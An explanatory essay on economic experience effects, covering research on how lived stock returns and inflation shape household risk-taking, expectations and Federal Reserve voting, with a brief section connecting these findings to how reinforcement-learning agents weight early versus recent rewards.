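# How early economic experience shapes beliefs and risk-taking, and whether early training does the same to learned agents

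## What is an experience effect?

Economists use the term "experience effect" for the extra influence an outcome has on people's beliefs or choices when they have lived through it rather than only known about it. For example, Americans who grew up during the Great Depression of the 1930s, known as "Depression babies", have a reputation for caution with money, and especially for staying out of the stock market long after the economy had recovered. *New Lessons from Behavioral Economics* (Malmendier and Hamilton, 2024) reports that only 13 per cent of those who were teenagers or young adults in the 1930s later invested in stocks, less than half the rate of any later generation.

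The 13 per cent figure proves little by itself, because people born around 1915 differ from people born in 1945 in many ways besides their experience of the 1929 crash. The economists Ulrike Malmendier and Stefan Nagel started the modern literature by comparing many generations with different market histories. In *Depression Babies*, a summary of that project, they gave two reasons why so few researchers had tested the popular story before. Researchers cannot use a single event to separate the effect of the downturn from everything else that marked the same generation, and the story conflicts with two assumptions that economists usually make.

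The standard assumptions are that people have stable tastes for risk, which booms and slumps do not alter, and that they form expectations from all the available historical data, without giving extra weight to the part they lived through. Under these assumptions, two investors with the same age, income and savings should put the same share of their money into stocks, even if one lived through a stock-market crash and the other read a full account of it.

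The condition about equal income and savings matters because a crash changes people's circumstances as well as their outlook. If someone lost a house in a slump and now has less to invest, that is an ordinary effect of being poorer. *Exposure, Experience, and Expertise* (Malmendier, 2021) gives a similar example from the pandemic, in which firms may have kept remote working simply because they had already paid to set it up. An experience effect is the difference that remains between people who went through an event and fully informed people in otherwise equal circumstances who did not. No survey can hold every circumstance equal, so researchers can only approximate this comparison.

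In a survey of the field, Malmendier (2021), in *Experience Effects in Finance*, condensed the evidence into four findings:

- Past experiences influence beliefs and choices for years and even decades.
- Recent experiences have more influence than earlier ones.
- The influence stays within the domain of the experience: the stock returns people have lived through predict whether they own stocks, and do not predict whether they own bonds.
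- Information that people have not gained by experience does little to remove the influence, which appears even among professionals such as central bankers.

Good experiences matter as well as bad ones. In a 2008 article, Kaustia and Knüpfer found that investors subscribed to more new share issues when their earlier subscriptions had paid off. Malmendier counts the article among the forerunners of this work.

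In the household data, having a college degree or above-median liquid savings made no detectable difference to how strong the effect was. This is evidence that education and financial means do not eliminate experience effects, but it does not show whether a particular piece of information, given at the right moment, might weaken one.

### Three separate claims

Talk of a generation "scarred" by a crash tends to run three claims together:

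- Outcomes that people lived through count for more than outcomes they read about.
- Old experiences still count decades later.
- Early experiences count for more than recent ones.

Someone can believe that outcomes people live through influence them more than outcomes they read about, and that this influence fades slowly, while denying that childhood experiences matter more than last year's. The evidence for each claim is different.

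Household surveys record when people were born and what they own, but rarely what they have read about market history. An experiment can control both what people experience and what they read. In *Description and experience*, Lejarraga, Woike and Hertwig (2016) gave 200 participants a hypothetical portfolio of €100 to divide each simulated month between a safe deposit and a fund that followed the Spanish stock index. The fund's returns were real index returns from July 1999 to September 2013, shown with false dates. Participants' pay depended on how their portfolio did.

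Fifty participants invested from the first month and went through a 57 per cent fall. Another fifty entered in month 40, after the fall. The remaining hundred entered in month 100, after studying a graph of past prices, which included the fall for half of them and began after it for the other half. The researchers compared all four groups over the same final stretch of the market. In a second experiment, with 161 new participants, they turned the price series upside down, so that the early crash became a boom. The table gives the average share of the portfolio that each group held in stocks.

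| Market history | Learned by investing | Learned from a graph |
|---|---|---|
| With the early crash | 22.4% | 37.1% |
| Without the early crash | 26.9% | 38.1% |
| With the early boom | 24.8% | 29.3% |
| Without the early boom | 16.2% | 27.3% |

Participants who learned from a graph behaved almost the same whether or not the graph included the crash or the boom. Those who had invested through the boom held 8.7 percentage points more in stocks than those who had missed it, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4 to 13 points. Living through the crash lowered stockholding by 4.5 points, but the interval runs from a reduction of 11 points to an increase of 1.7, so chance could account for the difference. The experiment therefore supports the claim about lived outcomes more firmly for good times than for bad, although popular accounts focus on bad times.

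The participants who learned by investing also took less risk overall than the graph readers, even after a boom. Lejarraga and colleagues suggest that people who follow a market month by month experience many small losses that are less noticeable on a graph. This general caution is separate from any memory of the crash. The participants were about 25 on average and were doing a laboratory task, so their behaviour cannot show what lasts for decades.

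Evidence on how long experience effects last comes from survey data on American households. Malmendier and Nagel summarise a person's market history as an experienced return, a weighted average of the yearly market returns since birth, and estimate the weights from the data. They used the result to project how long the crash of 2008 would matter. For someone aged 30 in 2009, the 2008 return carries 6.7 per cent of the total weight. Its share falls to 3.8 per cent by age 40 and 1.7 per cent by age 60.

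If every year of life counted equally, each would carry about 3.3 per cent of the weight at age 30, 2.5 per cent at 40 and 1.7 per cent at 60. The crash therefore starts with about twice an equal share and ends with roughly an equal share. Malmendier and Nagel conclude that most of the effect has gone after 30 years. On these estimates, old experience still counts in the sense that it fades slowly. The figures are projected from weights fitted to people of different ages at different dates, not measured by following the same investors for 30 years after 2008.

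The best-known estimates suggest that recent experience matters more than early experience. *Depression Babies* (2011), the article that reported the full results, states in its abstract that more recent returns have stronger effects, "particularly on younger people". Malmendier likewise writes in her introduction to *The Behavioral Economics Guide 2026*, edited by Samson (2026), that recent experiences matter most, though those from decades ago can still leave detectable traces.

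The phrase about younger people is easy to misread as support for the power of early experience. It describes how strongly people respond to a new event while they are young. It does not describe how strongly an event from their youth affects them when they are old. A toy example from Malmendier makes the difference plain. Suppose that a share has paid a dividend of 6 every year and now pays 12. All investors know the full record, but each averages only the years he or she has lived through, with weights that rise in a straight line towards the present:

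- An investor who has seen only the latest year expects 12.
- An investor who has seen two years gives them weights of one third and two thirds, and expects 10.
- An investor who has seen three years expects 9.

All three investors apply the same rule, which gives more weight to recent years. The youngest reacts most because the new dividend makes up a larger part of a shorter history. For the same reason, 2008 lowered the experienced return of a 30-year-old by about 3 percentage points and that of a 60-year-old by about 1.5. To show that early experience has a special effect, a researcher would need to find that a crash at age 20 affects a 50-year-old more than an equal crash at 45 does.

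### Beliefs, tastes and cached values

An experience can alter behaviour in more than one way. The Depression generation reportedly hoarded food as well as avoiding stocks. For example, a woman who went through shortages as a girl might at 70 still buy more tins of food than she can eat.

She may believe, unlike her neighbours, that another shortage is likely. Or she may agree with them about the odds but dislike risk more, so she will pay more than they would to avoid the chance of running out. Or she may buy extra tins without considering the odds or how she feels about risk, because buying them served her well in the past and she has kept a sense that it is a good thing to do. This sense is a cached value, which is a stored estimate of how good an action or situation is, used without working out its consequences again.

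She buys the same food in all three cases, but what would change her shopping depends on the cause. Good news about the food supply should correct a mistaken belief. If the cause is her taste for risk, the news would affect her shopping only indirectly, by making the gamble smaller. A cached value may stay the same despite the news, until she thinks the matter through or has thrown away enough spoiled food to revise it. Stock ownership is also hard to trace to a single cause, and Malmendier and Nagel say their measures of risk-taking probably reflect both beliefs and preferences.

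We can also distinguish two reasons she might value the full pantry. Its value is instrumental if she wants it as a means to something else, in this case having enough to eat, and intrinsic if she wants full shelves as an end, whether or not they will ever feed anyone. Suppose she becomes certain that the shops will never run short again. She will let the pantry run down if it was only a means and she thinks about what it is for, but she will keep it full if it has become an end.

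Her continued buying does not settle which of these is true. She may value the tins only as a means and keep buying them because she relies on a cached value she has not recalculated. An observer may be unable to distinguish an instrumental value that no longer serves its purpose from an intrinsic one.

### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of computer science in which a program, known as an agent, learns from the results of its own actions. The agent acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its estimate of how good that action is. In the simplest version the adjustment is

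new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward − old estimate).

The difference in brackets is the prediction error, the outcome received minus the outcome expected. The learning rate α is the share of that error which the agent adds to its estimate. With an estimate of 10, a reward of 4 and a learning rate of 0.1, the prediction error is −6 and the new estimate is 9.4. After twenty rewards of 4 in a row, the estimate has fallen to about 4.7, so the old value fades gradually. A constant learning rate favours recent outcomes, which is called recency. A rate equal to one divided by the number of outcomes seen gives a plain average, and a rate that shrinks faster than that favours the earliest outcomes, which is called primacy. Lejarraga and colleagues used a rule of this form to model what their human investors expected the market to return. An agent that learns this way is model-free because it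 stores values learned from reward, whereas a model-based agent learns how its world works and computes values from that.

People and trained agents can both keep valuations they formed from past outcomes, and later evidence may correct these only slowly. The human findings therefore raise the question of whether an agent can keep a valuation from early in training after later data no longer support it. They give no reason to assume that early training will outweigh later training, since people give more weight to recent experience.

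## Do people who lived through poor stock returns take fewer financial risks?

Malmendier and Nagel tested the story of the Depression babies using data from the Survey of Consumer Finances, in which interviewers ask American families what they own and earn. Each survey uses a new sample of families, so researchers cannot follow one family through life. But they can compare people born around 1930 with people born around 1950, and see how the difference changes between surveys.

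Malmendier and Nagel's study has two main versions. The 2009 working paper uses surveys from 1964 to 2004, and the article published in 2011 uses surveys from 1960 to 2007. Their estimates differ, so the figures below come from the working paper unless otherwise noted.

### Four measures of risk-taking

The sample has about 33,600 observations of households whose head was aged 25 to 74 and which had at least $100 in liquid assets, such as savings accounts, stocks and bonds. The study uses four measures of how much financial risk a household takes:

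- Stated willingness: from 1983, interviewers asked people whether they would take substantial, above-average, average or no financial risk in return for matching gains. About 29 per cent would take none.
- Stock ownership: whether the household held any stocks or stock funds. On average 28.5 per cent of American households did.
- Bond ownership: whether the household held any bonds. Even government bonds carry some risk, because unexpected inflation reduces what their payments can buy.
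- Share in stocks: the proportion of liquid assets that stockholders kept in stocks, which averaged 47 per cent.

People may disagree about what counts as "substantial" risk, and may not act on their answers. The three measures of what households own provide a check on those answers.

The researchers compared households after adjusting for income, education, race, marital status, number of children, retirement and pension type. They also adjusted separately for each age and survey year. The age adjustments matter because older people may invest cautiously for reasons unrelated to market history. A retired person, for example, has no wage to make up for a loss. The year adjustments remove anything that affects everyone at once, such as cheaper share trading.

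The researchers also assigned each household the market returns since its head's birth, whether or not the household had ever owned stocks. They used the yearly returns of the main American stock index after inflation, in a series that starts in 1871, and the returns on ten-year government bonds. They argue that people's actual experience of financial risk probably rises and falls with the market, even though it also depends on their past investments and their interest in economic matters.

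### Weighting a lifetime of returns

A 50-year-old has lived through about fifty yearly returns. The surveys could not give a reliable estimate of a separate effect for each, so the study combines them into one experienced return. The weights follow a rule with a single adjustable number, the weighting parameter λ:

weight on the return k years ago = (age − k)^λ ÷ the sum of (age − j)^λ for every j from 1 to age − 1.

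For a 50-year-old, last year's return has a weight of 49^λ before scaling, and the return from 49 years ago has a weight of 1^λ. Dividing each weight by their sum makes them add up to one. The table shows how the weight is distributed at age 50 for three values of λ.

| Part of a 50-year-old's life | λ = −0.2 | λ = 0 | λ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last year | 1.7% | 2.0% | 5.0% |
| A year three decades back | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.3% |
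| First twenty years together | 48% | 41% | 11% |

A λ of 1.5 is close to the American estimates for stocks. At that value, last year counts almost four times as much as a year 30 years ago, and the last ten years account for 43 per cent of the weight. The first twenty years get 11 per cent, about a quarter of what they would get if every year counted equally.

The researchers did not choose λ in advance. They fitted an equation of the form

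risk-taking = constant + β × experienced return + adjustments for age, year and household,

and looked for the values of β and λ that together best predicted what households did. The number β measures how strongly risk-taking rises with experienced returns. If people drew equally on the whole historical record, everyone interviewed in the same year would be using the same information. The year adjustments would absorb its effect and β would come out close to zero.

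### Results for American households

People who had lived through better market returns took more risk on all four measures. The researchers compared someone at the 10th percentile of experienced stock returns, an average of 5.9 per cent a year, with someone at the 90th percentile, at 11.0 per cent. For bonds, the same percentiles were −0.2 and 4.6 per cent. The table gives the difference between the two people in percentage points. The third column, which also adjusts for the household's liquid assets, multiplies the paper's estimates by the same gap in returns.

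| Measure | Effect of the better history | With equal liquid assets | λ (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses all financial risk | −6.2 | −5.1 | 1.466 (0.303) |
| Owns stocks | +10.6 | +7.7 | 1.300 (0.188) |
| Owns bonds | +11.0 | +8.6 | 0.597 (0.328) |
| Share of liquid assets in stocks | +5.7 | +5.7 | 1.553 (0.616) |

These differences are large. The chance of refusing all risk falls by 6.2 points against a base of 28.8 per cent, and stock ownership rises by 10.6 points against a base of 28.5 per cent. The effect on the share in stocks is more surprising than its size suggests, because economists have struggled to find household characteristics that predict how much stockholders invest. A college degree was the only other household characteristic in this study with a statistically significant link to the share.

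The surveys support greater weight on recent years more strongly for the three measures that use stock returns than for bond ownership. For the stock measures, λ is more than two standard errors (a measure of an estimate's uncertainty) above zero, so greater weight on early years is very unlikely. The bond estimate is within two standard errors of zero, and it falls to 0.347, with a standard error of 0.288, after the adjustment for liquid assets. Equal weight on every year of life would fit the bond ownership data about as well.

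The abstract of Malmendier and Nagel's 2011 article reports the same directions of effect and adds that people with poor histories are more pessimistic about future stock returns. *Macroeconomic Experiences and Risk Taking of Euro Area Households* (Ampudia and Ehrmann, 2015) quotes the article's main estimates, which put λ at 1.4 for stated willingness and 1.3 for stock ownership, with respective differences of 10.3 and 10 points between the 10th and 90th percentiles. The estimate for ownership therefore barely changed between the two versions, while the estimate for stated willingness grew by more than half.

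In their summary of the project, Malmendier and Nagel also used their estimates to calculate how much the 2008 crash would reduce stock ownership. Stocks lost about 36 per cent after inflation that year, compared with an average gain of 8.2 per cent a year since 1871. They calculated that this shortfall would lower ownership by about 6 percentage points among 30-year-olds, only about 20 per cent of whom owned stocks in 2007, and by about 3 points among 60-year-olds. The calculation leaves out any effect of lower demand on share prices, which might draw some buyers back.

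### Age, survey year and year of birth

Earlier researchers had tried to measure the lasting effect of a generation's experiences by adjusting for each birth cohort as well as for age and survey year. These three effects are hard to separate because birth year is survey year minus age. For example, a 50-year-old interviewed in 1985 was born in about 1935.

Suppose that stock ownership falls by one percentage point with each year of age, and that neither the survey year nor the year of birth matters. The same data could be described by saying that age does not matter, and that ownership falls by one point every calendar year and rises by one point with each later year of birth. Both descriptions predict the same figure for every person in every survey, so more data would not help anyone choose between them.

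The experienced return avoids the problem because it is calculated from actual market returns, which rise and fall irregularly. In the 1960s, older people had experienced lower average returns than young people because they had lived through the Depression. By the early 1980s, young people had the lower average, because the poor returns of the 1970s made up much of their experience, while older people had also lived through better decades.

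Malmendier and Nagel compared stock ownership among people over 60 with ownership among people of 40 or under. Even in the raw figures, ownership among the young fell relative to the old between the 1960s and the early 1980s, and rose again after the boom of the 1990s. This pattern would be expected if experience matters. If only age mattered, the gap between old and young would have stayed the same from one survey to the next.

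Generations may still differ for a reason that correlates with their market histories, such as schooling. The researchers tested this by adding as many birth-cohort adjustments as was mathematically possible. The experience effect then has to be estimated from changes within each cohort over time, which is a demanding test because the average return a person has lived through changes slowly.

The estimates for stock ownership and the share invested in stocks passed the test, although both became less precise. The estimate for bond ownership stayed about the same, but its standard error tripled, so it was no longer distinguishable from zero. The effect on stated willingness to take risks almost vanished, with β shrinking from −3.4 to −0.2 (standard error 1.0). The researchers concede that some other difference between generations could explain what people say about risk. The evidence for an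 experience effect is therefore stronger for stock ownership than for stated willingness to take risks.

### Wealth and reverse causation

Wealth might explain some of the link between past returns and risk-taking, because good returns make people richer and richer people can bear more financial risk. Someone who held stocks through the 1950s and 1960s would have both a good market history and a large portfolio. Adjusting for income and liquid assets partly addresses this problem. In the table above, the effect on stock ownership is about a quarter smaller when the comparison is between households with equal liquid assets. Surveys measure wealth imperfectly, however, so some of its influence may remain.

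Malmendier and Nagel reply with a test that does not depend on measuring wealth well. Good stock returns and good bond returns both make people richer, so if wealth were the explanation, each should raise ownership of both stocks and bonds. The researchers therefore put the two return histories into the same equation. The table gives their estimates of β, with standard errors in brackets. The estimates are comparable within a row but not between rows.

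| Measure | Effect of experienced stock returns | Effect of experienced bond returns |
|---|---|---|
| Owns stocks | 6.54 (1.41) | −0.62 (1.49) |
| Owns bonds | −1.73 (1.29) | 6.56 (1.40) |
| Share of liquid assets in stocks | 1.90 (0.57) | −1.18 (0.65) |
| Stated aversion to risk | −0.94 (1.70) | −5.16 (2.77) |

Good returns on one kind of asset showed no sign of raising ownership of the other, which counts against the wealth explanation. The researchers add that other studies found little effect of wealth on stated risk aversion or on the share that stockholders invest, so wealth could hardly explain all four measures.

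The result is again weaker for stated aversion to risk. When the equation includes bond returns, the effect of stock returns is too small and uncertain to distinguish from zero. The question is about financial risk in general, so there is no strong reason to expect answers to depend on stock returns alone. Still, this is a second test in which the link between stock returns and stated attitudes does not hold up.

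Causation could also run the other way. If people become more willing to take risks for some unrelated reason, they bid up share prices, which produces good returns. Returns and stockholdings are also linked mechanically. Somebody has to own every share, so when prices rise, stocks become a larger part of the average portfolio even if nobody has changed their mind.

The year adjustments address both points because they remove any change in mood or prices that all households share. The estimates come from differences between age groups and from how those differences change from survey to survey. The adjustments would not remove a change of mood confined to one age group, but such a change could produce a false result only if it were large enough to move prices for the whole market.

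### The shape of the weights

The weighting rule has only one parameter, so the weights can rise towards the present, fall towards it or stay level, but they cannot peak at, say, age 20 and decline on either side. The researchers also tried more flexible curves that allowed a hump or a dip in the middle of life, and report that weights that decline steadily into the past fit best.

They also argue that assuming the wrong shape for the weights should make the effect harder to find, because the calculated experienced return would then be a poor measure of what people went through. This is a good defence of the claim that experience matters, but a weaker defence of any claim about which years matter most, since that depends on the shape itself. Testing whether youth has a special weight of its own requires separate evidence.

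λ also depends on when each history begins. When the researchers started each history ten years after birth instead of at birth, λ for stock ownership fell from 1.16 to 0.38, and when they started ten years before birth, it rose to 1.65. They had expected both changes. If the years before age ten have little influence, a history that includes them needs a steeper curve to reduce their weight.

A value of λ is hard to interpret unless we know the age at which the weighting starts. Under the estimate that starts at birth, a 50-year-old gives last year a weight of 4.3 per cent and the year they were 20 a weight of 1.5 per cent, about a third as much. Under the estimate that starts at age ten, the figures are 3.5 and 2.1 per cent, so the year at age 20 gets over half as much weight as last year.

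Other checks changed the results less. The main findings held when the researchers included stocks in retirement accounts, for which they had figures only from 1989 onward, and when they allowed for possible similarities among households interviewed or born in the same year.

### From households to the market

If experience changes how much stock each household wants, the combined effect might show up in share prices. Malmendier and Nagel averaged experienced returns across age groups for each year from 1946 to 2004, giving more weight to groups with more liquid assets. They compared this average with the price-earnings ratio, which divides share prices by companies' average earnings over the previous ten years. The two series had a correlation of about 0.6. Both were high in the 1960s and 1990s and low around 1980.

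The researchers took λ from household behaviour without adjusting it to match prices, yet their value, 1.25, was close to the one that gives the highest correlation. This match makes the household estimates more plausible, but it is weak evidence that experience drives the market, because a long run of rising prices raises both the experienced return and the price-earnings ratio.

*Investor Experiences and Financial Market Dynamics* (Malmendier, Pouzo and Vanasco, 2019) develops the idea into a model in which several generations trade with one another and each learns only from the dividends of its own lifetime. The young react most to a new dividend, so they buy stocks from the old after a good surprise and sell to them after a bad one. This pattern weakens if everyone looks mainly at the last year or two, because the generations then base their beliefs on almost the same dividends and disagree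 less.

The same study repeated the test on American households and again found that differences in lifetime returns between cohorts predict who owns stocks and how much they hold. It also found more trading than usual when the cohorts' experiences had diverged further. The study is a useful extension, but it uses the same survey and shares an author with the original, so it provides little evidence about whether the effect exists elsewhere.

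### Households in the euro area

Ampudia and Ehrmann applied the method, using the original computer code, to a survey of more than 58,000 households in eleven euro-area countries. They had only one round of interviews, mostly from 2010, so they could not track how the gap between old and young changed over time and compared countries instead. National stock markets had moved fairly independently since 1930, so young people in some countries had lived through better returns than old people in others.

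The overall effects were close to those in the United States. Households at the 90th percentile of experienced returns were about 7 percentage points more likely to accept some financial risk than those at the 10th, and 11 percentage points more likely to own stocks. The researchers also ran a placebo test, assigning each age group in each country the market history of another, randomly chosen country. These histories did not predict stock ownership.

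Two results from the United States did not carry over to Europe. Experienced returns seem to have influenced whether European households invested in stocks at all, but they had no significant effect on how much existing stockholders held. In the United States, they influenced both decisions. The separation between stocks and bonds was also weaker in Europe, where experienced bond returns had a significant effect on stock ownership and only a marginal one on bond ownership. Ampudia and Ehrmann had expected weaker results for bonds because government bond yields in the euro area had almost converged between 1999 and 2010, which left less variation to study.

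The European weights also favoured recent years much more heavily. The estimate of λ was 3.9 for stated willingness and 5.2 for stock ownership, compared with 1.4 and 1.3 in the American article. With a λ of 3.9, a 50-year-old gives 9.5 per cent of the weight to last year, 4.3 per cent to the year ten years ago and 1.4 per cent to the year twenty years ago. The first twenty years of life together receive about 1.3 per cent, compared with 11 per cent in the American example.

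The timing of the interviews may explain much of this difference, since every household had just lived through the crash of 2008. Ampudia and Ehrmann divided the countries by how badly the crash had hit them. In Finland, France, Greece, Italy and Portugal, where stocks had fallen by 52 per cent on average, they estimated λ at 10.9, which means that the most recent year makes up more than a fifth of the total weight a 50-year-old gives to past returns. In the other countries, where the average fall was 36 per cent, the results were close to those for the full sample. The weighting parameter therefore appears to depend on recent events rather than being a fixed rate at which people forget.

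In *Comments on*, his discussant slides on the study, the economist Vellekoop questioned the comparison between countries. Finland and Portugal differ in their institutions and investment habits as well as in their stock returns. Ampudia and Ehrmann adjusted for each country separately, which removes differences that affect all residents equally but not those that affect only some ages, such as a pension reform that encouraged younger workers to buy stock funds. The American study has a stronger design in this respect because it measures the gap between age groups in the same country at many dates.

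Vellekoop also doubted that households "experience" stock returns when so few of them own stocks. Only 13 per cent of households in the euro-area sample did, and 3 per cent in Greece. A separate analysis of crashes partly answers this doubt, because it requires only that people noticed the market collapse. Ampudia and Ehrmann counted the years in each person's life when the national market fell by more than 20 per cent. Each additional such year lowered the chance of owning stocks by about 2 percentage points, on top of the effect of average returns.

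This result is more fragile than the main one. It lost statistical significance when the researchers stopped weighting the countries by population, or when they left out immigrants, which also meant dropping France, Spain and the Netherlands for lack of data. Because a crash in 1950 counts as much as one in 2008, the result also can't show whether old crashes keep their full influence.

The finding on booms changed between versions of the study. In 2015, Ampudia and Ehrmann found no separate effect of booms on stock ownership. The published version, *Macroeconomic experiences and risk taking of euro area households* (Ampudia Fraile and Ehrmann, 2017), reports that booms raise ownership but that the effect eventually fades, while households still remember crashes. In the laboratory experiment by Lejarraga and colleagues, living through a boom had a clearer effect than living through a crash.

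## Does living through high inflation keep expectations high?

Inflation surveys measure expectations more directly than stock ownership does, because interviewers ask people how much they think prices will rise. People who have lived through high inflation expect higher inflation for years afterwards, but the effect fades as they live through years of lower inflation.

In *Learning from Inflation Experiences*, Malmendier and Nagel (2016) used 57 years of American survey data to test whether living through high inflation keeps people's inflation expectations high. The detailed figures below come from their 2012 working paper of the same title, whose main estimates match those of the published article.

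### Learning from a lifetime of inflation

The model treats each person as a simple forecaster who looks for a pattern in the inflation of his or her own lifetime. The pattern has the form

inflation next quarter = a + b × inflation this quarter + an unpredictable part.

The number b measures persistence, or how much of one quarter's unusually high or low inflation carries over into the next. Inflation tends to return to a long-run average of a ÷ (1 − b).

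Beliefs about how persistent inflation is can matter as much as beliefs about its average. Suppose inflation is now 9 per cent, and two people agree that it averages 3 per cent in the long run. Someone who thinks that 80 per cent of any deviation from that average carries over each quarter will forecast about 6.5 per cent for the coming year, while someone who thinks that only 20 per cent carries over will forecast about 3.4 per cent.

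People don't know a and b, so they estimate them from experience. Each quarter they compare actual inflation with their forecast, and revise both numbers in the direction that would have made the prediction error smaller. The size of the revision depends on

learning rate = θ ÷ age in quarters.

The formula would give a rate above one in the first few months of life, so the model caps it at one, which excludes anything from before birth.

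θ does the same job as the weighting parameter λ in the study of stock returns and is roughly equal to λ + 1, so a value of 1 gives every quarter of life equal weight and higher values favour recent quarters.

Malmendier and Nagel found that recent inflation affects expectations more than inflation in childhood, though they designed their model to allow for the reverse, perhaps through the worries of parents. They estimated θ at 3.044, with a standard error of 0.233, so equal weights fit poorly and greater weight on early years fits even worse. At this value, a 50-year-old gives about half of the total weight to the last ten years, 15 per cent to the period between 20 and 30 years ago, and 6 per cent to the first twenty years of life.

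### A worked example

A 30-year-old has lived through 120 quarters, so her learning rate is 3.044 ÷ 120, or about 2.5 per cent. A 60-year-old has lived through 240 quarters, so hers is about 1.3 per cent. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose both estimate only the average level of inflation and ignore persistence.

A 30-year-old and a 60-year-old both expect 3 per cent inflation, but inflation for the quarter turns out to be 9 per cent at an annual rate, a prediction error of 6 points. The 30-year-old raises her estimate by 0.15 points and the 60-year-old raises his by 0.08.

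These revisions are small, but they add up if high inflation continues. The table shows the same two people over five years of 9 per cent inflation and then ten years at 3 per cent.

| Time | Aged 30 at the start | Aged 60 at the start | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3.0% | 3.0% | 0.0 |
| After five years at 9 per cent | 5.3% | 4.3% | 1.0 |
| After five more years at 3 per cent | 4.5% | 4.0% | 0.5 |
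| After ten years at 3 per cent | 4.0% | 3.8% | 0.2 |

The gap narrows because the younger person still has the higher learning rate when inflation falls, so her expectation comes down faster than his, just as it rose faster. After ten calm years, both still expect inflation to be higher than it is, but her being young during the high inflation makes little further difference.

In surveys, the gap also narrows because new people replace those who age out of the younger group. Someone aged 30 in 1999 was a small child for most of the 1970s, and the model gives those years very little weight.

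### Evidence from American households

The University of Michigan's Survey of Consumers has asked Americans since 1953 whether prices will go up over the next year and, in most periods, by how much. Malmendier and Nagel averaged the answers of people aged 25 to 74 by year of birth, which gave them 8,215 observations up to 2009. Their inflation figures start in 1872, so they cover every respondent's whole life. For surveys that asked only about the direction of prices, they estimated percentages from the shares of people who answered "up" and "down". The results barely changed when they left these surveys out.

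They then fitted an equation of the form

expected inflation = β × forecast from lived inflation + adjustment for the survey quarter.

As in the study of stock returns, the adjustment removes the effect of anything that influences all ages equally, such as news reports of professional forecasts. The estimate of β was 0.672 (standard error 0.076), so when the inflation two generations have lived through implies forecasts that differ by 1 percentage point, their stated expectations differ by about two thirds of a point.

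The gap between age groups was largest in the late 1970s and early 1980s, when people under 40 expected inflation to be as much as almost 3 points higher than people over 60 did. Older people had also lived through the low inflation of the 1950s and 1960s. The gap narrowed slowly and did not close until the 1990s. The gap was wider than in the worked example partly because younger people also had more reason to think high inflation would persist.

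The researchers tested whether young and old people have different expectations because they buy different things and so face different price rises. Neither an official price index for the elderly, which starts in the early 1980s, nor petrol prices accounted for the differences. However, when the researchers used only the years from 1984 onwards, β fell to 0.41, so the effect was weaker in these calmer decades but still clearly present.

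Expectations formed this way also seem to influence borrowing. The 2016 article reports that differences in inflation experience help explain which households borrow, which lend and what kind of mortgage they choose. In *The Long Shadows of the Great Inflation*, Botsch and Malmendier (2021) link the high inflation of the 1970s to how common fixed-rate mortgages are in the United States. About 80 per cent of mortgages there have a fixed rate, whereas variable rates are the norm in most countries.

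### Why the average learning rate stays constant

Each person's learning rate falls with age, but the population's average need not fall, because older people die and young people with short histories take their place. The average stays the same as long as the mix of ages does.

Malmendier and Nagel found that a constant rate of 1.8 per cent a quarter came closest to the average of everyone's weights. Other economists had arrived at 1.8 to 2 per cent by fitting constant-rate models to national figures. At a rate of 1.8 per cent, a quarter's inflation loses half its weight in the average forecast after about nine and a half years.

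The researchers estimated θ only from differences between generations, without using the overall level of expectations. The model's average forecast still accounted for 56 per cent of the variation in that level, which is good evidence for the model.

Past inflation can therefore lose influence on average expectations faster than on individual ones. If θ were 1, each person would weight every year of life equally until death, but the average would still lose old data as the people who had lived through it died. So a constant learning rate in national figures does not show that any individual learns at a constant rate.

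The researchers also calculated which constant rate would have produced the most accurate inflation forecasts. For most of the period it was around 8 per cent a quarter, more than four times the rate that matches people's expectations. Households and professional forecasters both gave old inflation data more weight than was useful for forecasting.

### Policymakers at the Federal Reserve

Members of the Federal Open Market Committee, who set US interest rates, are a hard test for the theory because they know the country's inflation history and have expert staff to forecast inflation. Commentators call members "hawks" if they favour higher rates to restrain inflation, and "doves" if they are more willing to keep rates low to support growth and jobs.

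In *The Making of Hawks and Doves*, Malmendier, Nagel and Yan (2020) calculated the forecast implied by the inflation each committee member had lived through. They took θ from the household study rather than fitting it to the committee, and the voting results were similar for values between 2 and 4. Because they assumed the weights, the study provides evidence that experience matters to experts, but little evidence about how much their early years count.

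The most direct test uses the inflation forecasts that members submitted between 1992 and 2004, after seeing the staff forecast. Malmendier and colleagues modelled each member's forecast as a mixture of the staff forecast and the one implied by the member's own experience. They estimated the weight on experience at 37 per cent, with a standard error of 10 percentage points. The economists Christina and David Romer had earlier found that the committee's departures from the staff forecast made its own forecasts less accurate.

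Much of this evidence comes from meetings where the whole committee departed from the staff forecast toward its members' average experience. Comparing only members at the same meeting roughly doubled the estimated weight on experience but made the estimate much less precise.

Voting records cover a longer period, with 659 meetings from 1951 to 2014. Members rarely dissented, casting 265 hawkish and 160 dovish dissents among 7,350 votes. A member whose experience implied inflation 0.1 percentage points higher, a typical difference between colleagues, was 1.2 percentage points more likely to cast a hawkish dissent and 0.8 points less likely to cast a dovish one. Each change is about a third of the usual rate, which is 4.0 per cent for hawkish dissents and 2.4 per cent for dovish ones.

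The effect on speeches was smaller. The researchers searched 4,294 speeches by 86 members for phrases such as "high inflation" or "low growth", and scored each speech from −1 (entirely dovish) to +1 (entirely hawkish). The same 0.1-point difference in experience raised the score by about 0.03, a sixteenth of its standard deviation. The measure is crude because the average speech contained only two or three such phrases.

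Experience may also have affected the interest rates the committee set. By a rough calculation, a committee that relied only on staff forecasts would have set similar rates in the late 1980s and 1990s, but rates 0.5 to 1 percentage point lower in the 2000s. The calculation ignores how the economy would have responded to lower rates.

Henry Wallich, a governor of the Federal Reserve from 1974 to 1986, was born in Germany in 1914 and lived through the hyperinflation of the early 1920s as a child. By one count he dissented 27 times, more than anyone else in the Fed's history, almost always in favor of tighter monetary policy.

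At ordinary rates of inflation, the model would give a 60-year-old man's experience between the ages of 7 and 10 about 0.3 per cent of the weight. But German prices rose so fast in 1923 that, for a policymaker who lived through it as a child, a few quarters would have dominated the model's forecasts for the rest of his life. The researchers therefore used American inflation for his history and estimated a separate effect for him. He was about 8 percentage points more likely than similar colleagues to cast a hawkish dissent. His record fits the idea that the effects of an extreme early experience can last for half a century, but one man's votes cannot establish it.

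### Appointment and schooling

Members' views may have sources other than experience. A president who is worried about inflation may appoint hawks, and economists of the same generation may have learned the same theories at university. Bordo and Istrefi (2018), in *Perceived FOMC*, used newspaper reports to classify committee members over 55 years and found that the press saw about 70 per cent of them as consistent hawks or doves. They link members' leanings to both the ideology of their education and their early economic experiences.

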